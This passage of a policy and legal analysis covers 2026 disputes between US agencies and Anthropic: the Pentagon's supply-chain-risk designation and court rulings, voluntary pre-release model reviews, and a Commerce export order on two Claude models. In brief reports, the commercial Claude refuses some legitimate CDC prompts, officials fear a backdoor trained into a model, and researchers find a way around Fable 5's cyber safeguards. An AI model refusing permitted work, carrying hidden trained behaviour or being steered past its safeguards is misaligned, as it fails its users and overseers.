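The government believed that testing the model couldn't settle these doubts. Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles it calls a constitution, and the government feared that the company could secretly train its moral and policy views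 into a future version, whatever the contract said. Declining to buy Claude wouldn't remove the risk either, because contractors might build the model into systems they sold to the Pentagon.

This is a persuasive reason to choose another supplier, and neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to do that. The evidence that Anthropic might tamper with its model was much weaker. According to the California ruling, a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it. The government retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

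The incidents were also less alarming than they first sounded. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation arose from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities or about the operation itself. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

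### The California ruling

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. On August 27 Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

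Much of her evidence came from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum said that the risk had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits were two years old, but officials mentioned a supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public.

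The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that officials trying to punish speech wouldn't have kept negotiating. Lin instead took the continued talks as a sign that officials had been willing to sign a deal once they had made a public example of the company.

The timing doesn't clearly support either explanation. Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24 if Anthropic rejected a contract term, and Anthropic's public statement two days later also announced its final refusal, so either the statement or the refusal could have prompted the response. But a department worried only about reliability would not have needed to stop private companies from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, or to list hostile press coverage among its reasons.

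Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and business without first giving the company a chance to respond, and that it hadn't shown an urgent reason for skipping that step.

Lin also found that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings exceeded any power in Section 3252 and that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon admitted procedural mistakes, and Lin held that they weren't harmless. The law required officials to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which ones they had considered. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

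Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision.

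### The D.C. Circuit ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

The second case went worse for Anthropic. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

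The Pentagon reconsidered the designation at Anthropic's request and reaffirmed it on June 3, after the company had spent three months under it. Anthropic then filed a second petition so that the court would review that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

On September 25 the panel upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The outcome depended largely on two verbs in the statute. Anthropic argued that the law should cover only people with harmful intentions, because Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors.

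The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires bad intentions or secrecy. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the model works, and so denies the user those tasks. The majority said that the law concerns what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons.

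The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and people usually expect the last item in such a list to be the same kind of thing as the others.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson took that view in her dissent, which also relied on the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception to commit deliberately subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Under the majority's definitions, she warned, a contractor becomes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A satellite company whose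 software blurred images of hospitals could arguably qualify. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion to the company and then given it a fair chance to respond. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

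The two courts therefore gave conflicting accounts of why Hegseth acted, partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's order and the ban on contractors' private dealings, which contain the best evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to defend as a purchasing decision. Its ruling doesn't bind Lin, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. The government's appeal of her March order had been on hold there until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

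### What the Pentagon gained

Of the four matters, the dispute mostly concerned deployment. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use in ordinary bargaining, before Hegseth made his threats. The threats produced no concessions on the two remaining limits. The rulings don't describe any demand about whom Anthropic hired or which foreign investors it kept.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect research direction. The majority took into account both the restrictions a developer trains into its model and the terms of the developer's contracts. A lab that wanted to stay eligible for Pentagon work would have a reason to train its models to refuse fewer military requests, or to build a separate version for the government.

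Anthropic also had some leverage. Within weeks of Mythos's limited release in April, senior White House officials were discussing the model with Amodei, and the press reported that NASA and the NSA had begun to use it. A smaller company whose product was in less demand might well have accepted the Pentagon's terms by the February deadline.

Other suppliers have reason to be more careful. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become warier of publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce vendors. Companies that give in quietly leave no court record, so outsiders will have trouble telling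 how often companies give in.

A lab could avoid a demand like Hegseth's by declining defense work, but that wouldn't protect it completely. The heads of other agencies can also use Section 4713, and Hegseth's announcement was aimed at Anthropic's private customers as well as its military ones. Lin blocked it after 27 days, which is quick for a lawsuit, but customers had time to start looking for other suppliers.

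On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can use Section 4713 to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, despite Lin's ruling on the other designation.

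## Voluntary government review of AI models before release

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military could do with a finished model. Pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it, lets officials get involved earlier. American labs take part voluntarily, and the executive order that set up the current scheme does not authorize licensing. But a lab that refuses may lose contracts or security help, and officials can use other laws to act on what they learn from a review. One recent report says officials have already stopped several models, but gives almost no evidence.

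### What the testing agreements provide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the center in August 2024, when it had a different name. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

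By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't see what a model could do for an attacker if it refuses dangerous requests. Experts from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The center can also test models after release.

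NIST is vaguer about what the companies receive. It mentions shared information and "voluntary product improvements", which presumably means testers tell a lab about weaknesses and the lab decides whether to fix them. Such feedback could be valuable if the testers draw on classified knowledge. The announcement doesn't promise contracts or quick approval, and it doesn't explain what happens if a lab and the government disagree about a model.

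The renegotiation shows one weakness of such agreements, since two labs had settled their terms with one administration and the next one got them changed. NIST attributes the changes to the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan but does not say what changed, so it is hard to tell whether the labs gave up anything important.

Outsiders also lost a way to check the results. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

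### The executive order of June 2

The administration argued for much of the spring about who should control testing. The Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry all wanted different things, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, and CAISI's testing announcements disappeared from NIST's website during the dispute.

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft had proposed a 90-day review period. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. Some officials had earlier compared their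 plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. But the May draft already made review voluntary and ruled out licensing, as Tech Policy Press points out.

Trump signed a milder version on June 2. Under the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to set up a scheme with these features:

- Covered frontier models: the scheme applies to models whose advanced cyber abilities reach a certain threshold. Agencies set the threshold through a classified testing process and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
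- The NSA's role: the NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting White House, Pentagon and cybersecurity officials. The Commerce Department helps design the scheme but isn't on the list for this decision.
- Early access: developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Confidentiality: the access comes with "appropriate" terms on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, including terms on how the government may use what it receives.
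- Trusted partners: the government and the developer work together to choose who else gets the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
- No licensing: nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Under the text, the 30-day period ends when the lab plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as the last month before public release. The partners would normally have the model for a while before the public does, so a public launch could come much more than 30 days after the government first gets the model.

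Choosing the NSA makes sense technically because the agency knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone else in government. But a month of private access to a powerful model could help it find weaknesses that it would rather exploit than report. The order leaves agencies and developers to decide how the NSA may use the model.

The licensing clause only stops officials from claiming that this section lets them require a license, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Louise Marie Hurel recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay for the British defense think tank RUSI. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so if an official leaked a lab's secrets, the lab would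 have to sue under a contract or some other law.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the framework with invited companies, then declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that even unclassified documents don't have to be broadcast to everyone. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

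Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies take part in each review. They have encouraged labs to send models nearly ready for release, which should limit how much the government learns about early research.

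The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. It isn't clear from the account whether these are the government's employees or the lab's. If the limit covers the lab's employees, it would reduce the risk of theft but could also slow research, because labs use their new models to help build the next ones.

The day after the briefing, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies the administration might extend the reviews to open models. A voluntary scheme would be harder to run for these models because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

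The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. On June 24 the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models, after OpenAI, Google and others had submitted theirs (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*). Meta was taking part by August. Public pressure may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company.

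### The task force under Jay Clayton

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. It is called the "Super Intelligence Force" because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

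Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has concentrated on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

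In early December the task force got the six companies to accept dates for their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies face no stated penalty for missing a date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

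These promises affect how the companies organize themselves, but the companies still choose their own staff and auditors. The government therefore has much less control than the Pentagon has over a foreign-owned contractor, whose outside directors it must approve. Still, the promises may have more legal force than they appear to, because Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. A lab that advertised an outside audit and then skipped it might be sued.

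As intelligence director, Clayton oversees the agencies that know most about foreign spies, and he can bring several parts of the government together. But his position also creates a risk, because he presses labs to keep their safety promises while having influence over the NSA, which decides which models need review, and over the intelligence the labs might want.

### The report of rejected models

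VandeHei (2026) made a much stronger claim in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He compared this to a "secret regulatory regime" and said that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

VandeHei's claim about rejected models is one sentence long. He doesn't name a model, company, official or date, or say what legal power the administration used. He says only that he picked up information while traveling between Washington and San Francisco that week. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly confirmed finding weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which supports another part of his article. That suggests he had good sources on the cryptography dispute, but it doesn't confirm the claim about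 rejected models.

The wording could also describe very different events. Officials might have forbidden a launch, asked for another week of tests, or refused to let an agency buy a model that the public could still use. The wording could even refer to Fable 5, which was already public when the government acted. In another known case that spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give an early version of Mythos to 70 more organizations, citing national security and doubts about the company's computing capacity. Anthropic announced wider access on June 2, according to RUSI, so the objection didn't limit access for long.

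Even if officials did hold models back, this may not have been because the government had leverage over deployment. A lab may have chosen to fix its model before release because testers showed that it could break into hospital networks, which is how the review is meant to work. The government had leverage if the lab disagreed but gave in because it feared losing contracts. VandeHei doesn't say which happened.

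### When a voluntary review stops being voluntary

A lab can decide whether to submit a model, whether to wait the full 30 days, and whether to follow officials' advice afterward. The order's text covers only the first two decisions. A lab could submit every model willingly and still feel unable to release one that officials disliked.

A company that refuses to take part from the start may already face consequences, even though the order sets no penalties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a company may be at a disadvantage in getting government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or trusted partner status. According to TechTarget, taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

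The government was also preparing security help that a lab would find hard to replace. A separate national security directive required agencies to create a partnership program by October to share threat intelligence with frontier AI companies and test models with them, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. If agencies gave this help only to labs that submitted their models, they would gain a say over deployment in exchange for protection. The order doesn't link the help to model submission, and a lab could reasonably ask for a written promise that the two will stay separate.

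In May, sources at AI labs said the companies were working with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because it was challenging its supply chain risk designation in court. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little power to refuse a voluntary request. But Anthropic had kept its two limits on military use under much heavier pressure, so its cooperation with reviews may partly reflect its own concerns about dangerous models.

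After a review, the government knows more about what a model can do. If it finds a serious danger, it could use export controls or procurement law, which are available whether or not the lab agreed to the review. This makes submitting a model riskier for the lab, but officials would be irresponsible to ignore a real danger just because they learned of it through a voluntary program.

Officials could also favor some labs by reviewing their models faster. A review can take up to thirty days, so officials could clear one lab's model in a week and take the full month over a competitor's. No one has publicly accused them of this, but there is no published standard for how long a review should take. A lab whose competitor is about to launch would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

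Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider which employees they will need for classified evaluations and whether those employees have security clearances. Suspending one tester's clearance could therefore interrupt a review.

Critics say the program is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", as quoted by Semafor. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, makes a similar argument and wants the government to regulate labs instead of individual models, according to SmarterX. The clearest test of whether the program is voluntary would be for a lab to release a model after the 30 days against officials' advice. Neither the labs nor the government has reported such a release.

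### Bargaining company by company

Writing for RUSI, Hurel also warns of capture, meaning that governments could shape what the labs sell, though the term usually refers to an industry gaining control over its regulator. Without common rules on access, each lab negotiates its own terms in private. It can't easily tell whether officials asked its competitors for the same thing, and it may accept a bad condition because it fears that others already have. Giving the government early access can also bring a lab commercial advantages, which makes it harder to refuse the government's terms. Hurel thinks a shared standard would make it easier for labs to resist this pressure, though it wouldn't remove it.

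The renegotiated CAISI agreements are consistent with this argument, although no outsider knows whether the new terms were worse for the labs. The framework was more of a group effort, since three labs commented on the same draft. But this creates the more familiar kind of capture, because the largest companies helped write rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read. Semafor reports that companies that officials didn't brief may decide not to take part because they know too little about the reviews.

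Hurel contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office request information and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. The European system is more coercive because companies that break the act can face large penalties, but anyone can read what the AI Office may demand. In the American system, the order is public, but the threshold is classified and only participants can see the detailed rules.

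Powers set out in published rules don't guarantee good access to models. RUSI acknowledges that labs are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. American testers often receive models without their safeguards, even though they can't demand such access. A lab may share more with an agency that can't fine it, which is a good reason to keep at least some testing voluntary.

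Quiet cooperation can also be faster. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued in May that testing was urgent and that the president could set it up while Congress worked on a law, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Agencies finished the framework two months after Trump's order. A public rulemaking would probably have taken longer, while labs were releasing models with new cyber abilities.

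Some details have to stay secret. An account of exactly how a model broke into a test network could help someone attack a real one, and foreign spies could use a list of delayed models to choose which labs to target. In the encryption case, the labs told the NSA about their progress, and it stayed secret for months while officials prepared a public warning. VandeHei, who called the reviews a secret regime, still thought this cooperation was smart. Other critics think the government should do more. Representative Don Beyer considers the June order too weak, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

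These arguments justify classifying test results and attack methods but are much less convincing as reasons to hide the procedure. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework will keep changing, but agencies routinely revise published rules. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the program works.

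Hurel recognizes that standards bodies work slowly, and proposes starting with minimum disclosure rules and published criteria for what triggers a review. She also asks whether testers need 30 days or whether that was just the period both sides would accept. Officials could answer this, name the agencies involved and explain how they choose trusted partners, and none of that information would help anyone attack a network.

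## The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic made promises that also cover its future models. No court ruled on whether the requirement was legal.

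### From the launch to the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that use its models to defend software. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch, and that a person close to the company told Reuters officials had approved its release.

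Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model in the United States or abroad. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

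The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

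Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that, and Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Lutnick. Two more letters followed.

| | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | License needed for every foreign national | No license for organizations on a government list or their foreign employees | No license |
| Fable 5 | License needed for every foreign national | No change | No license |
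| Anthropic's foreign staff | License needed for both models | No license for Mythos 5 | No license |
| What Commerce could still do | Grant or refuse license applications | Change the list at any time, or adjust the license requirement | Reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |
| End date | None | None for the remaining controls | Controls end at once; none announced for the commitments |

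The June 26 letter restored access to Mythos, the less guarded model, first, which makes sense because Commerce knew who would be using it. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026). American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first, while Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

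### How dangerous was the reported problem?

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason from the one officials gave in public. He cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models and, as Gizmodo noted, didn't mention cybersecurity. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the rest of the government's account, which is summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the flaw, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his view, the flaw made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls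 on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a longer account published after the controls ended. The company said the reported method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from several weaker models already on the market, including some made by its competitors. Anthropic had still trained a new safeguard that blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time.

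On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They thought the threat was overstated and asked the government to lift the restrictions. The signers knew the subject well, but some had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, had been using Mythos.

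Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the original and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were good, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about the model, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global. The public has no published assessment to compare with Kessler's assurance that the government had assessed the risk, or with Anthropic's account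 of what CAISI thought.

### The legal grounds for the order

Lutnick's June 12 letter was an is-informed letter, a notice from Commerce telling one company that it needs an export license for a named item. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a published rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval.

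Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
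- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Neither ground clearly supports a ban on every foreigner. Section 744.22 covers particular countries, yet the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Canadian programmer. Section 4817 directs the commerce secretary to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, according to the text on govinfo. Mayer Brown thinks officials had a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide license requirement on that worry.

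Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress expressed similar doubts in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the act required. They also asked whether other models could do the same things, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

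### Deemed exports and online access

Export law applies to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, so a researcher with a green card could have kept using the models under Lutnick's order, while a colleague on a temporary visa could not.

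The rule fits some AI work fairly well. An employee who handles the model weights has access to the technology itself, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both treat the weights as a plausible subject for export controls. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest when applied to Anthropic's own staff, but applying it to them could also do the most harm to the order's purpose. Rozenshtein points out that it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that a lasting rule of this kind would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit abroad.

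An ordinary user, though, sends questions to the company's servers and gets answers back, but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud computing industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In a 2016 rule, Commerce added that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it.

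In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown reasonably takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needed more authority, but a bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt.

Commerce has two possible replies, although it hasn't had to make either in court. One is based on distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this, so it could hardly argue that online access reveals nothing about a model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations don't treat handing over the finished program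 as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein offers the other reply. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be technology. This is a better argument, because a user does receive the answer. It would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order covered all use of the models, including help with French homework. To defend a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also didn't say which controlled items the models might help someone develop.

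If Commerce's interpretation is correct, it affects many companies besides Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which of their foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly through a sales tool or coding program. Employers using a controlled model would have to sort their staff by nationality, and some would probably find it easier not to hire foreigners for jobs that involve the model.

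### How far courts can review export controls

Anthropic had won a temporary court order against the Pentagon in less than a month, but it would have had fewer arguments against Commerce. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a part of the export control act, exempts most decisions under the act from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those provisions require agencies to consult the public about new rules and let judges strike down arbitrary or poorly explained decisions. Without them, a company generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the evidence justified an export control.

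A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. The first argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 2022, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, challenged its place on the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign buyers. Commerce had listed the company for using forced labor, which the company denied. The company sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority, and both the trial judge and the appeals court refused.

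An American lab would have a better case than the textile company did. It could argue that answering questions online isn't an export at all, citing Commerce's own opinions, and add free speech and due process claims. Judges may also be more receptive now. Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security and expects the Administrative Procedure Act to apply to more of its security work. But this trend helps less where Congress has written an explicit exemption, as it did for export controls. Moloney (2025) similarly complains that Entity List listings protect national security but often lack transparency, take a long time and get little judicial review.

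Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, partly with developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

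Legion said that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the basis for most American sanctions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to block it in the meantime. Its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have conflicted directly with the exemption. Its argument under the sanctions law was more unusual. That law protects the free flow of "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion said that the protection covered Fable 5.

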